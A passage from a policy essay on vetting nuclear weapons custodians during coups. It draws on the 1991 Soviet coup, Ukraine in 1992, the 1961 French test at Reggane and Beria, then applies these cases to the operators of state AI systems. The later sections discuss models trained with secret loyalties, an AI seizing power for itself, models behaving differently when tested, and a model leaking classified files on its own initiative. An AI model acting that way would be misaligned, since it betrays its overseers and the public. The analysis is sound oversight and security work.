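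Both accounts could be true if the commanders made their agreement after the morning alert. But the alert reached Shaposhnikov's own aircraft, so his opposition did not stop it. Sokov's evidence from Khabarovsk comes from one unnamed witness, and the commanders had good reason afterwards to present themselves as opponents of a failed coup. The chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, claimed he never used the command system. Sokov doubts this because someone must have ordered the alert.

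If the navigator was right, the custodians at Khabarovsk did what the plotters wanted. They may still have been loyal, since the order came from their usual superiors and they had no way to find out that the president was a prisoner.

### Choosing a country in 1992

The coup collapsed within three days, but the Soviet Union dissolved in December, leaving custodians in Ukraine with an oath to a state that no longer existed. The new governments put the nuclear forces under a joint command led by Shaposhnikov, which was supposed to answer to several presidents but in practice answered to none.

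Shaposhnikov sent a cable ordering troops in Russia to swear allegiance to Russia, and it also went to units in Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. By mid-February 1992 about half the officers of a heavy bomber division at Uzin had sworn allegiance to Ukraine instead. Their commander, General Mikhail Bashkirov, said he had refused an order to move the bombers to Russia. In May the custodians of two warhead stores at air bases also took the Ukrainian oath. This gave Ukraine physical possession of some warheads, though not the codes to arm them. The last of the custodians changed sides only in 1993.

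A sober, skilled and honest custodian could still have chosen either Russia or Ukraine. His decision may have depended on where his family lived or who could pay him. Sokov considers the motivation of military personnel the strongest defense against losing weapons in a crisis, but he warns that they become free to choose whom to serve once their state disappears. Both claimants were recognized governments, and Ukraine eventually sent all the warheads to Russia.

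### The French test in Algeria

In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from granting Algeria independence. One of them, Maurice Challe, had commanded all French forces in Algeria until the previous year. At Reggane, about 1,000 kilometers south of the coast, scientists and soldiers were preparing to test a nuclear device.

General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test unit, reported to Paris. The surrounding base reported to Paris for nuclear work but to the regional Sahara command for defense and public order. When the regional commander, General Gustave Mentré, joined the rebels, the base had two rival chains of command. The table follows Bruno Tertrais's reconstruction in Sokolski and Tertrais.

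| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Night of April 21–22 | The generals take Algiers |
| April 22–23 | De Gaulle's government orders an early test; Challe asks Thiry to delay it |
| April 23 | Mentré sides with the rebels; his headquarters tells Sahara units to obey Challe |
| April 24 | The base prepares to fire the next morning |
| April 25, about 2 a.m. | The generals give up in Algiers |
| April 25, 3 a.m. | The base, unaware of this, cuts communications with Algiers |
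| April 25, 6:05 a.m. | The device explodes |

Challe and Thiry knew each other well from the air force. Yves Rocard, one of the program's leading scientists, recalled that Challe asked Thiry not to set off his "little bomb" because it would "always be useful". Thiry answered vaguely. Some witnesses thought he sided with the rebels for a day, others that he was waiting to see who would win. A forecast of bad winds for April 24 gave him an acceptable reason to wait.

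Some soldiers on the base sympathized with the rebels. The base's commander kept the armored troops in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. The scientists pressed Thiry to detonate the device. By one account, an engineer drove its core to the test tower in a small Citroën while the armed convoy traveled empty.

Historians disagree about why the test took place when it did. Donald Brennan wrote in 1968 that France had fired the device to keep it from the rebels. In 2008 the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins dismissed the story as a rumor after talking to French officials. Tertrais takes a middle position. Technicians had postponed the test to May 1 because the device wasn't ready, and de Gaulle then moved it earlier. Three men who had worked with him said in the 1990s that he wanted to show who was in charge. He seems to have wanted a successful test, since he could have ordered the device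 destroyed immediately if he had feared losing it.

Thiry's reasons were probably different. Sandstorms spoiled the conditions on the last night, and Pierre Billaud, the engineer who coordinated the device's design, said that Thiry would normally have postponed the test. Thiry went ahead, at least partly because he feared that someone might seize the device. It yielded about one kiloton, although its designers had expected between 6 and 18.

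The evidence for these motives comes largely from memoirs and from interviews given decades later. The presidential archives open to Tertrais had no details. France has since declassified many more nuclear documents, but most concern its later tests in Polynesia, according to The Conversation. A more recent article in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, still relies on Tertrais for the argument that the coup hastened the test.

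Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk, since the rebels had no plan to capture it and needed their troops in the coastal cities. In the same volume, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan object that the outcome depended on Thiry, who seriously considered the rebels' request. These views are compatible, because the coup ended before Thiry's choice could matter much. If it had lasted a month, Thiry, who was undecided, might have given the rebels a nuclear device to bargain with.

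### Why nobody lost a weapon

Vetting probably deserves little of the credit, because the people who divided the leadership had passed it. The Soviet plotters ran the defense ministry and the KGB, de Gaulle had appointed Challe to command in Algeria, and Lin was Mao's chosen heir. There is no evidence that a background check or an interview predicted what Thiry or the Khabarovsk custodians would do. American scientists who later visited Chinese nuclear sites found that China relied on "politically reliable" guards, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*. That standard is of little use when politicians are fighting each other.

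Professional norms had mixed effects. They probably helped Nie and Zhou keep the nuclear program running, and they may have led the Soviet commanders to resist the plotters. But obeying orders is also a professional norm, and it is presumably why crews near Khabarovsk prepared for nuclear war on behalf of the plotters, who had detained the president.

Technical and physical barriers deserve more credit. The device at Reggane was not a usable bomb, because its core and explosives were in separate stores and the machinery for final assembly was in a tower about 50 kilometers away. The designers may have chosen this arrangement for convenience rather than security, but the effect was the same. In Ukraine, the custodians could hand over warheads but not the codes. Such barriers delay anyone trying to use a weapon, and delay was enough in France and Moscow, where the coups failed within three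 days.

Requiring two people to act together also helps, as long as they decide separately. Suppose each of two officers has an 80% chance of siding with the government and otherwise sides with the rebels. If they decide independently, both will back the government 64% of the time and the rebels 4% of the time. They will disagree the other 32%, and the weapon will stay where it is. If they belong to the same circle and always decide alike, the chance that both back the rebels rises to 20%. A ruler who fills a crew with members of one faction therefore weakens this protection, even if he thinks he has chosen the most loyal people.

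Luck also played a part, and three cases are too few to show how large a part. If each crisis had carried a 20% risk of losing a weapon, the chance of getting through all three without losing one would still have been 51%.

A government could give custodians a rule for times when the leadership is divided, such as keeping every weapon in storage until two separate offices confirm who is in charge. At Khabarovsk, that rule would have kept the bombs off the aircraft. But doing nothing can help one side, as at Reggane, where Challe was asking Thiry to do nothing. The rule would also leave a force less able to answer a foreign attack during a coup, so a government that fears a surprise attack may be unwilling to adopt it.

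## How the organization that vets can gain political power

The KGB was supposed to protect the Soviet leadership from plots, but its chairman joined the 1991 coup attempt against Gorbachev. Any ruler who relies on an organization to tell him whom he can trust runs a similar risk, because he usually can't check its answers himself.

### How a vetting body builds power

A vetting organization's power starts with the information it collects. People in the PRP must agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records, and the Department of Defense tells commanders to watch for secrets that could expose someone to blackmail. The aim is to stop outsiders from exploiting these secrets, but the vetters who learn them could do the same.

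The vetting body also decides who may hold key posts, and it can make officers dependent on it by being lenient as well as by being strict. An officer it cleared despite a hidden affair or a brother abroad is indebted to it in a way that one with a clean record is not, and knows that it can reopen the case.

An organization that vets candidates can fill posts with its clients by rejecting other people, even if it can't appoint anyone. Suppose that a fifth of the qualified candidates are its clients, and that it can turn down two people for each vacancy before anyone complains. If it rejects only people who aren't clients, a client gets the post 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). After ten vacancies, one for each post in a crew of ten, about five members would be clients.

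With so few posts, the bias is also hard to prove, even for someone who knows who the clients are, because about 12% of honestly chosen crews would include four or more of them by chance. In a force of 1,000, chance could not plausibly explain 400 clients.

By then the ruler may find it hard to restrain the vetters. They could publish what they know, and their clients could stop cooperating. He would also need someone to investigate them, and most people with the right skills already work for them. But a ruler can sometimes do it, as Xi Jinping did when he removed Miao Hua, who had controlled both loyalty screening and careers in the Chinese military.

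### Why rulers set up rival agencies

Rulers who fear a coup often have several organizations watch one another. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this and found five common elements:

- relatives and members of trusted ethnic or religious groups in the posts that matter most in a coup;
- a second armed force to balance the regular army;
- several security agencies with overlapping duties, which monitor the army and each other and report to the ruler separately;
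- technical skill in the regular army;
- enough money to pay for all of this.

Separate reporting lines keep any one security chief from controlling what the ruler hears. They matter less if the ruler can fill every important post from his own family. An extended family could supply a crew of ten, but it could rarely fill every important post in an army. Quinlivan calculated that a community would need more than 70,000 members to supply the lower ranks of a single division, even if every man aged 20 to 39 served.

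The political scientist Sheena Greitens argues that rulers can't design a secret police to deal equally well with every threat. Sino-NK's *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (2017) summarizes her argument. A ruler who mainly fears rivals inside the regime creates competing agencies and staffs them from a narrow group. One who mainly fears a popular uprising does better with a single agency that recruits widely and knows the population. Greitens thinks the choice depends on which threat seems greater when the ruler takes power, so he may be left with a design that doesn't suit the threats he faces later.

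Vetting involves a similar dilemma, because rival agencies tend to withhold information from each other. Suppose that 1% of candidates are disloyal, and that investigators find unexplained money for 60% of disloyal candidates and 10% of loyal ones. They find secret foreign contacts at the same rates, independently of the money. If a candidate has both, an agency that knew only about the money would put the chance of disloyalty at about 6%, while one that knew about both would put it at about 27%. If two rival agencies each know one of these facts, both may clear the candidate.

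A ruler who divides security among several chiefs is harder to overthrow but can be easier to assassinate. Suppose each chief has a 5% chance of turning against him. With one chief, the risk is 5%. With three who decide independently, the risk falls to 0.7% if two must cooperate to seize power, but rises to 14% if any one of them could kill the ruler alone.

Both dangers became real in South Korea. President Park Chung Hee had balanced several security organizations against each other. On October 26, 1979, Kim Jae-gyu, director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot and killed Park and the head of the presidential guard, who was Kim's rival, at dinner. General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the command that watched military officers for disloyalty, took charge of the murder investigation. On December 12 he used the investigation to arrest the army's chief of staff without the new president's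 prior approval, and by the next morning he controlled the army. He became president in 1980.

Chun's post gave him a legal pretext, and his agents reportedly listened to other commanders' telephone calls. He also belonged to a private network of officers who brought troops into Seoul that night, and the investigation probably would not have been enough without those troops.

The broader evidence on coup-proofing is mixed. By Quinlivan's count, Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then ruled the country until he died in 2000.

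*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that coup-proofing methods delay coups but don't necessarily make officers less inclined to overthrow their rulers. In a hypothetical example, a ruler who faces a 10% risk of being overthrown each year has a 41% chance of losing power within five years, and one who faces a 2.5% risk each year has a 40% chance of losing power within 20 years.

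Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting it. Their study deals with military coups and doesn't count security chiefs who get their way by threatening to open a file. There seem to be no good figures on how common that is.

### Lavrenty Beria

Lavrenty Beria oversaw the Soviet atomic project from its expansion in August 1945 until his arrest, but he ran the police for only part of that time.

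| Period | Who ran the police |
|---|---|
| August 1945 to January 1946 | Beria ran the interior commissariat, and his former deputy ran state security |
| January 1946 to March 1953 | Other men ran both |
| March to June 1953 | Beria ran a single merged ministry |

Stalin kept the two jobs apart for most of these years. In May 1946 he gave state security to Viktor Abakumov, who was not one of Beria's men. In 1951 the police arrested many of Beria's clients in his native Georgia, and his success with the bomb did not protect them.

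Within the atomic project, Beria could protect people whom ordinary Soviet vetting would have rejected. Yuli Khariton's father had died in a Soviet camp and his mother had emigrated, but Beria kept him as scientific head of the weapons laboratory because the project needed him. Khariton must have known that this protection could easily end.

But the physicists did not become Beria's political faction. They tested a hydrogen bomb less than seven weeks after his arrest, and Khariton kept his post until 1992. Beria also could not punish scientists as he pleased. Pyotr Kapitsa left the project after complaining about him to Stalin in 1945. Kapitsa later lost his institute but stayed free, reportedly because Stalin told Beria not to touch him.

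On March 5, 1953, the day Stalin died, his successors merged the police ministries and put Beria in charge. For the next 16 weeks he had access to the police files on his colleagues, and his ministry supplied their bodyguards. He appointed his own men to run the police in many regions. Timofei Strokach, a police chief in western Ukraine, said that Beria's officials told him to collect information on the failings of local party leaders, and that Beria dismissed him for warning the party.

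These powers made Beria dangerous to all his colleagues, which helped Nikita Khrushchev unite them against him. On June 26 army officers arrested Beria at a meeting in the Kremlin. According to the participants' later accounts, some of the officers entered in the defense minister's car because the guards at the gate worked for Beria. The army held him in a military bunker rather than a police prison. His deputies did not rescue him. One, Sergei Kruglov, took over his ministry, and another, Ivan Serov, became the first head of the KGB in 1954.

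Vetting gave Beria information and influence over appointments, but most of his power came from Stalin's backing over many years, a seat in the party's top body, armed police troops and an enormous supply of prison labor. None of this gave him control of the army, which decided the outcome. The bomb was no use to him either, since he would have needed the air force to deliver it.

Running the Soviet nuclear weapons project let Lavrentiy Beria withhold information from his colleagues. After his arrest, they told the party's Central Committee that he had approved the hydrogen bomb test without consulting them.

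Much of the evidence about Beria's plans comes from the men who had him shot in December 1953. They also accused him of working for British intelligence, which few historians believe. He may have been preparing to seize power, or trying to survive among rivals who would have destroyed him.

His successors split the KGB from the interior ministry and put it under closer party supervision. Even so, in 1964 the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, helped remove Khrushchev.

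### How the American rules could be misused

No American official is known to have used the PRP to purge political opponents, but the rules could allow it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), which sets the policy behind the PRP manual, defines reliability as a combination of traits, including "unquestioned loyalty and allegiance to the United States". Since loss of confidence makes decertification mandatory, a commander who doubts a technician's loyalty could claim that the rules require it, even if the technician has never failed a test or missed a shift.

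Other people can check most of the mandatory grounds for removal, such as a revoked clearance, but only the commander knows whether he has lost confidence in a technician, and why. He may have seen the technician skip steps, or a superior may have told him that the technician criticizes the president.

Decertification is officially not a punishment. A similar rule helped John VanderMolen in court, but such a rule also lets the military remove someone without the proof that a punishment would require, and without a specific charge that the person could try to disprove.

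A purge could begin with a few senior appointments, because each reviewing official screens the certifying officials below them. In the Department of the Air Force, the vice chief of staff certifies the heads of the major commands. If a certifying official loses that role, the reviewing official appoints a replacement.

The commander of US Strategic Command certifies some of the generals and admirals who serve on the aircraft that can launch land-based missiles. The commander answers only to the secretary of defense and the president, so review would presumably fall to political appointees.

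### Safeguards on the vetters

A separate medical authority makes it harder for a commander to remove someone by inventing an illness, but it does little to stop a commander who cites loss of confidence, which requires no diagnosis. The doctors also have to be independent. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed healthy dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", which gave the authorities a medical excuse to lock them up.

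Review by a superior does not protect people from political pressure that comes through that superior. A reviewer from another service would be harder to pressure, though the secretary of defense could still do it.

A commander's written reasons for decertifying someone are useful if they include facts that someone else can check. The Department of Defense doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be, so a commander might write only that he has lost confidence in the person. The Air Force also destroys the file after a rejected decertification, which removes evidence that could show the commander acted in bad faith. An outside inspector could keep a sealed copy that never goes into the person's record.

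An Air Force request for reconsideration goes back through the officials who made the decision, but the Energy Department offers a hearing. Under the rules in eCFR's *Office of Hearings and Appeals*, people who lose their HRP certification can bring a lawyer and question witnesses under oath, and an administrative judge then issues written findings. The revocation becomes final if the person does nothing for 20 working days, according to FindLaw's *Request for reconsideration or certification review hearing*.

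They also have to show that the revocation was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge must resolve any doubt against them. This rule is reasonable for someone who may be drinking, since a mistake could cause an accident, but it is a bad rule for accusations of disloyalty, which are almost impossible to disprove completely. The government could keep it for health and safety cases and require positive evidence in loyalty cases.

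The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which oversees inspections of the PRP, is separate from the armed services but answers to the same secretary of defense. Its inspectors could easily spot a missing interview, but to detect political bias, they would have to compare the people whom commanders removed with similar people who stayed.

Published statistics could reveal a large purge if they used the right categories. The Department of Defense's recommended form for annual reports lists nine reasons for decertification, and loss of confidence is not among them. Commanders would probably report those cases as "personal conduct", since the manual mentions loss of confidence under that heading. A separate line for loss of confidence in a public report would make a sudden rise easier to see. In a crew of ten, however, a single removal is 10% of the crew, and only someone who reads the file can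 judge whether it was political.

Fixed terms keep the head of a vetting organization from spending decades accumulating secrets and people who depend on their favor. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for almost 48 years, including the period when it investigated federal employees for President Truman's loyalty program, and he collected damaging information about politicians. In 1971 President Richard Nixon considered forcing him out but worried that he might retaliate, and Hoover stayed until he died the next year. In 1976 Congress limited later directors to a single ten-year term.

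A limit on how long a vetter may serve does not protect one who refuses to help with a purge. FBI directors have such a limit, and presidents still dismissed directors before their terms ended, in 1993 and 2017. The Department of the Air Force sets a minimum term, normally 18 months, for the active-duty personnel who administer the reliability program at each base. But they only handle the paperwork, and the commanders who decide whom to certify have no guaranteed minimum. A fixed term would protect those commanders better if a superior had to justify any early removal to a court or legislature.

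## What nuclear vetting suggests for the operators of state AI systems

Nuclear programs decide which posts need vetting before they vet any people, and a government that runs an AI system could do the same. The list of posts would have to be short. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's in-house AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Holding all of them to nuclear standards would take a program more than 100 times the size of the PRP in 2016. Most users can only give the system tasks, but a few people who work on it can change how it responds to everyone.

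### The posts that matter

The Department of Defense's test for posts in nuclear command and control suits AI systems well. It classes people as critical if they could harm the performance of "near-single-point-failure elements". The department's manual doesn't define the phrase, but engineers normally use "single point of failure" for a part whose loss stops the whole system. "Near" presumably adds parts with only a weak backup. A related entry, on nuclear material, covers anyone who could divert it while "acting alone".

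For an AI system, the test could be whether one person alone could alter, misuse or disable it before anyone else could notice and undo the damage. The table applies this test to the main posts. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Its standing instructions are the text it receives before every task.

| AI post | What one person might do | Nearest nuclear post | PRP class |
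|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model or alters its weights | Build in a hidden bias or weakness | Technician who modifies warheads | Critical |
| Sets standing instructions | Change how it treats every case | Preparer of targeting material | Critical |
| Grants access | Let in someone unvetted | Issuer of keys and codes | Controlled |
| Deploys new versions | Put an altered system into use | Person able to transmit a release order | Critical |
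| Reads or deletes logs | Erase the evidence of misuse | Alarm monitor | Controlled |
| Evaluates the system | Pass a dangerous version | Weapons inspector with access | Same as the post inspected |
| Shuts it down | Stop it needlessly, or fail to stop it | Person able to transmit a termination order | Critical |

The nuclear classes seem too low for two of these posts. If an alarm monitor at a weapons store ignores an intruder, guards and locks are still in the way. But someone who deletes an AI system's logs may destroy the only record of what happened, and someone who grants access can give it to themselves. Both posts belong in the highest class unless the system automatically copies the logs to a place the operators can't reach.

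An operator can lock others out of a system without breaking in. In 2008 Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's fiber-optic network. The network kept running, but nobody else could administer it until he gave the passwords to the mayor from jail. A jury convicted him in 2010. Childs claimed he was protecting the network from incompetent managers, so an interviewer looking for dedication might have rated him highly.

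### Fewer people to persuade

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could make it easier to seize power, because plotters would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. They describe three dangers. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that obey only him. A developer or insider could give a model a secret loyalty during training, which might then spread to every agency that used it. Or a few people could keep a far more capable system to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

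If each person a plotter approaches has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot, a plot that needs 1,000 officials has a 0.004% chance of staying secret. One that needs 12 operators has an 89% chance, and one that needs three has a 97% chance. The Malmstrom cheating shows that large groups can keep quiet together, so the 0.004% figure is too low, but a small group would still be easier to keep quiet.

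One objection is that software can't yet occupy a capital city, so controlling it might not be enough to take power. In August 1991 three officials were enough to isolate Mikhail Gorbachev from his nuclear console, but the coup collapsed within days. The objection is strong for a system that pays benefits but weaker for one that directs police or armed drones. Courts, opposition parties and other agencies could also use AI to detect or resist a plot, if their systems were as good as the plotters'.

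Another objection is that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and his colleagues recommend this, but it works only if the people who can retrain the system leave the refusal in place. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant added that plotters would put themselves at risk, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and with few people left to control it, the AI could more easily take power for itself.

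The argument depends on future capabilities, and nobody has carried out such a coup. Screening might catch an engineer with a secret loyalty who plans to sabotage a model, but it offers no protection against a leader who openly orders the engineer to do it. A leader who chose the engineer for personal loyalty would find it easier to have that order obeyed.

### Who vets AI staff now

The US government mostly applies its ordinary security rules to people who work on its AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues list the main ones: a common set of guidelines for granting clearances, continuous vetting under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, and monitoring of what users do on classified networks. Agencies must also meet the minimum standards that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center publishes for insider-threat programs.

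These rules mainly protect secrets. Someone who sets the instructions for an unclassified benefits system might need only a lighter background check instead of a clearance, even though one sentence they write could affect millions of claims.

AI companies largely vet their own staff. In 2023 several voluntarily promised the White House that they would run insider-threat programs and limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these promises into a scoring guide. It gives a company no credit on the access promise for restricting access to code or data, because that promise concerned weights. It scores companies on whether they have such controls, which is easier to establish than whether the controls would stop anyone.

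The nearest thing to a reliability program for AI staff is a March 2026 draft by a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sorts staff into five levels by how close they come to the most sensitive models. At the lowest level, the company runs basic checks. At the top two, it interviews the candidate and their references and verifies what they say. Only people at the top level may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs. Two people must authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models.

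The draft describes a standard the task force wants companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029, not current practice. The task force calls the draft's five levels the best approximation of government clearances that private companies can manage, and openly asks whether that is good enough. Although companies can call references, they can't search an intelligence agency's files.

Other proposals are less detailed. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security needs most. Vetting adapted to AI work was among the priorities, but not among the ten they rated most important. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five parts of a national program. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that a congressional commission has called for a government effort modeled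 on the Manhattan Project. If Congress funded one, nuclear-style vetting would probably come with it.

Nationality complicates all of these plans. An American clearance normally requires citizenship, and export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreigners. Banning them would be simple but would miss many insider threats. Pistillo and colleagues name five people who misused their access to American national security information, including the spies Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, and all five were Americans.

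Most of these proposals are meant to keep a foreign government from stealing or sabotaging AI models. The SL5 draft describes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and up to $1 billion. The same measures do not necessarily protect a country from its own government.

### Position lists, screening and health checks

The list of posts that require vetting is the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy, and software could make it more accurate. The PRP reviews its list once a year, but an agency can check every night who has permission to alter an AI system. The agency should check permissions rather than job titles, because an engineer may still have access from a previous job.

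The nightly check should include AI agents, which may hold the same permissions as staff. Pistillo and colleagues think the government should test models before giving them access, monitor them continuously, and define what behavior would disqualify them. Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave* that AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness, and that outsiders may subvert them. Existing insider rules mostly refer to a "person", so an agent with an administrator's powers may fall outside them.

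Testing a model is easier in one respect than vetting a person, because an agency can run the same test on it thousands of times. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently in real use than in such tests. Copies of a model also tend to have the same flaws, so a two-person rule adds little protection if copies of one model fill both roles.

Background checks carry over reasonably well because debts, lies and foreign contacts matter in both fields. The PRP's computer misuse factor is an obvious one to adopt, but it needs changing. The manual lists youth as a mitigating circumstance for poor personal conduct but not for breaking into a computer. A certifying official could still excuse a teenage break-in, and often should, since some good security engineers started that way.

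The requirement for a positive attitude toward the work is a poor fit for AI, because an evaluator who distrusts the system may test it harder than an enthusiast would.

Medical checks matter less for most of these posts, because a colleague can review an engineer's change before it takes effect, whereas a drunk technician can drop a warhead before anyone can intervene. The exception is whoever has to stop a malfunctioning system at short notice. A brief fitness test before each shift, like the Russian one, would suit that job better than a yearly review of everyone's psychiatric history. The PRP's lifetime ban on people who have used hallucinogens would exclude skilled people for little benefit.

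### Peer reporting, separate custody and removal

Peer reporting works poorly when misuse looks like ordinary work. A missile officer would find it strange if a colleague carried a warhead component to his car. But an AI engineer sees colleagues edit instructions and copy files all day, and a harmful edit may be one line long. Malmstrom's crews at least knew about the cheating, whereas AI operators might not know there was anything to report. Requiring a second operator to review each change is therefore a better safeguard than a general duty to watch colleagues.

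Separate custody works less well for software than for warheads, because a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals on the server, with nothing visibly missing. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that anyone with unthrottled access could easily copy weight files, even though they can run to terabytes.

Slowing the connection helps, because a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to leave over a gigabit-per-second line but about 185 days over a megabit-per-second line. The SL5 draft includes a physical limit on connection speed, meant to work even if the other defenses fail. The drawback is that large legitimate transfers have to be made on encrypted drives.

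In a government agency, an AI model's connections to the agency's records and powers may be more dangerous to misuse than its weights. A thief who copies the model behind a benefits system can't cut off anyone's payments with it, because the copy has no connection to the payment records. An agency can adapt the Soviet practice of keeping warheads apart from missiles by having one office control the model and another control its connections, so that neither can misuse the whole system by itself.

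An agency can remove an AI operator more quickly than it can decertify a missile officer, but the removal is less complete. It can cancel the operator's account in seconds, but the operator may already have copied files, created a hidden account or introduced a flaw into the model. After removing someone for cause, the agency should change the shared passwords, review that person's recent changes and, if there is any doubt, restore an earlier version. These steps cannot recover copies that the person has already taken outside the agency.

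### When the order comes from above

An agency that copied the nuclear system would also copy its weakness against unlawful orders from above, because it could vet every engineer and still have no check on the person who directs them. The PRP manual doesn't require the reviewing official to hold a PRP post unless other duties call for it, and presidents and ministers are outside the program.

AI operators can often judge whether an order is lawful more easily than Harold Hering could. Someone told to change how a tax system selects people for audit can read the new instruction, ask whom it affects and wait two days for a lawyer's advice. Operators lose this advantage when the system directs weapons or responds to cyberattacks, because a delay may be dangerous.

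Unlike a warhead, an AI system could also refuse a task. But a government that applies insider-threat rules to models may train them not to refuse. Pistillo and colleagues count "whistleblowing" by a model among the behaviors that could damage national security, because a model that secretly sends classified files to a journalist has leaked them. That concern is fair, but it would be safer to let a model decline an unlawful task and report it to a designated inspector than to remove its ability to object.

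### A twelve-operator agency

A hypothetical agency uses an AI system to decide welfare claims for five million people. It has twelve operators, and no section can make a change alone.

| Section | Operators | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | Alter a test copy of the model | Touch the live system |
| Instructions | 2 | Draft changes to the standing instructions | Approve or deploy them |
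| Review | 2 | Read the logs and approve changes | Write changes or delete logs |
| Access | 2 | Open and close accounts, including connections to claim records | Open accounts for themselves |
| Deployment | 3 | Put approved versions into use | Write or approve changes |

All twelve posts would count as critical. Evaluators from another public body would test each version, and that body would automatically receive a copy of the logs. Someone must be able to stop the system at all hours, but staffing one seat around the clock takes about four people working 40-hour weeks, and two seats take more than eight. The agency would therefore make changes only during office hours. At night one duty officer, vetted to the same standard, could stop the system but not alter it, and payments already approved would continue. Restarting it would take two operators.

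Suppose the director wants the system to send fraud investigators the claims of people who attended anti-government protests. One operator must draft the instruction, a second must approve it and a third must deploy it. If each has an independent 30% chance of refusing, all three will comply about 34% of the time (0.7³).

That figure assumes the director can't choose who does the work. If he can, he needs only one willing person in each of the three sections, and the chance of finding them is:

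$$(1-0.3^2) \times (1-0.3^2) \times (1-0.3^3) \approx 81\%$$

A random rota that the director can't alter would protect the public more than adding several operators. If an operator falls ill, the next person on the rota should take over. If an operator refuses an order, it should be put on hold until someone outside has reviewed it.

#### Refusing and reporting

An operator who refuses an order would write down the reason and send it to a lawyer outside the agency. The director could not count the refusal as a loss of confidence. If the lawyer found the order unlawful, the matter would end there. If the lawyer found it lawful, the operator could step aside once without penalty, but someone who kept declining lawful orders would have to move to other work. This answers most of Judge Robb's objection in the VanderMolen case, that an organization can't keep people who choose which legal orders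 to follow.

Reporting is harder to protect, because the director could easily guess which of twelve people had complained. The outside body could reduce this risk by examining a random sample of changes every week. The director would then not know whether an inspector's question came from a tip or from the sample.

#### Who certifies the operators

In the American PRP, the commander certifies the crew. If the director of a state AI system with only twelve operators had that power, he or she could replace most of them within a few years. The outside body would therefore certify the operators and have to confirm any removal. The director could suspend an operator on full pay for ten working days, which is long enough to deal with drunkenness or theft. The outside body also needs checks, since vetters can build up power too.

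A vetting program for the operators of state AI systems would record health, conduct and allegiance as separate grounds. A doctor's opinion might justify a suspension for illness, but a claim of disloyalty would need evidence of an act, such as passing data to a foreign government. Voting for the opposition or criticizing a minister would not count as disloyalty.

#### Replacements

Vacancies would give a director the best opportunity for a purge. If four operators refused an order and left, the director could cite an emergency to bring in friends on interim certifications. To prevent this, the outside body would certify four reserves in advance and fix the order in which they are called. The reserves would train on a test system with invented claims and have no access to the real one. If fewer than eight certified operators remained, the agency could keep running the last approved version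 but could not change it.

Finding the reserves would take time. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) reports that most American AI security experts work outside government, and that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) suggests a reserve of technical staff who keep their private jobs. Such a reserve would suit this agency, but the outside body would have to watch for conflicts of interest if a reservist worked for the company that supplied the model.

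#### What the plan leaves open

The largest gap in vetting is at the supplier. The agency would probably buy its model from a company, where far more than twelve people may have had a chance to tamper with it. RAND outlines several ways to set security standards for such companies, including a program in which the government authorizes developers whose systems it may use. The government could make vetting of the developer's key staff a condition of authorization.

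The plan would also make the agency slower. If a faulty instruction caused the system to underpay disabled claimants, they could not wait a week for a review, so two deployment operators could immediately restore an earlier approved version. This would undo many errors without letting anyone introduce something new. No arrangement of operators would help if a legislature passed a law that penalized protesters, because the outside lawyer would have to call the order lawful.

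### The case against

#### Lost talent

Government AI jobs are hard to fill even without nuclear-style vetting. The America First Policy Institute blames cumbersome hiring and uncompetitive pay, among other things. If a ban on foreigners, a strict drug rule and a demand for medical records each independently ruled out a fifth of qualified candidates, only about half would remain.

This is a good reason to drop rules that add little safety and to keep the list of vetted posts short, but a weaker reason to have no vetting, since a government can afford to pay twelve people well.

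#### Intrusion

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends screening new employees for "dark personality traits" such as deceitfulness and emotional coldness. It also recommends watching employees for stress, money trouble, late work, bragging and suspicious office hours. Many engineers would show several of these signs in the week before a deadline. Nearly everyone flagged would be harmless, and the employer would have collected a great deal of private information about them.

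Recording what operators do to the system is less intrusive and more relevant, but it would miss someone whose gambling debts had made them open to a bribe. There is therefore a case for checking the finances of the few people in critical posts.

#### Suppressed dissent

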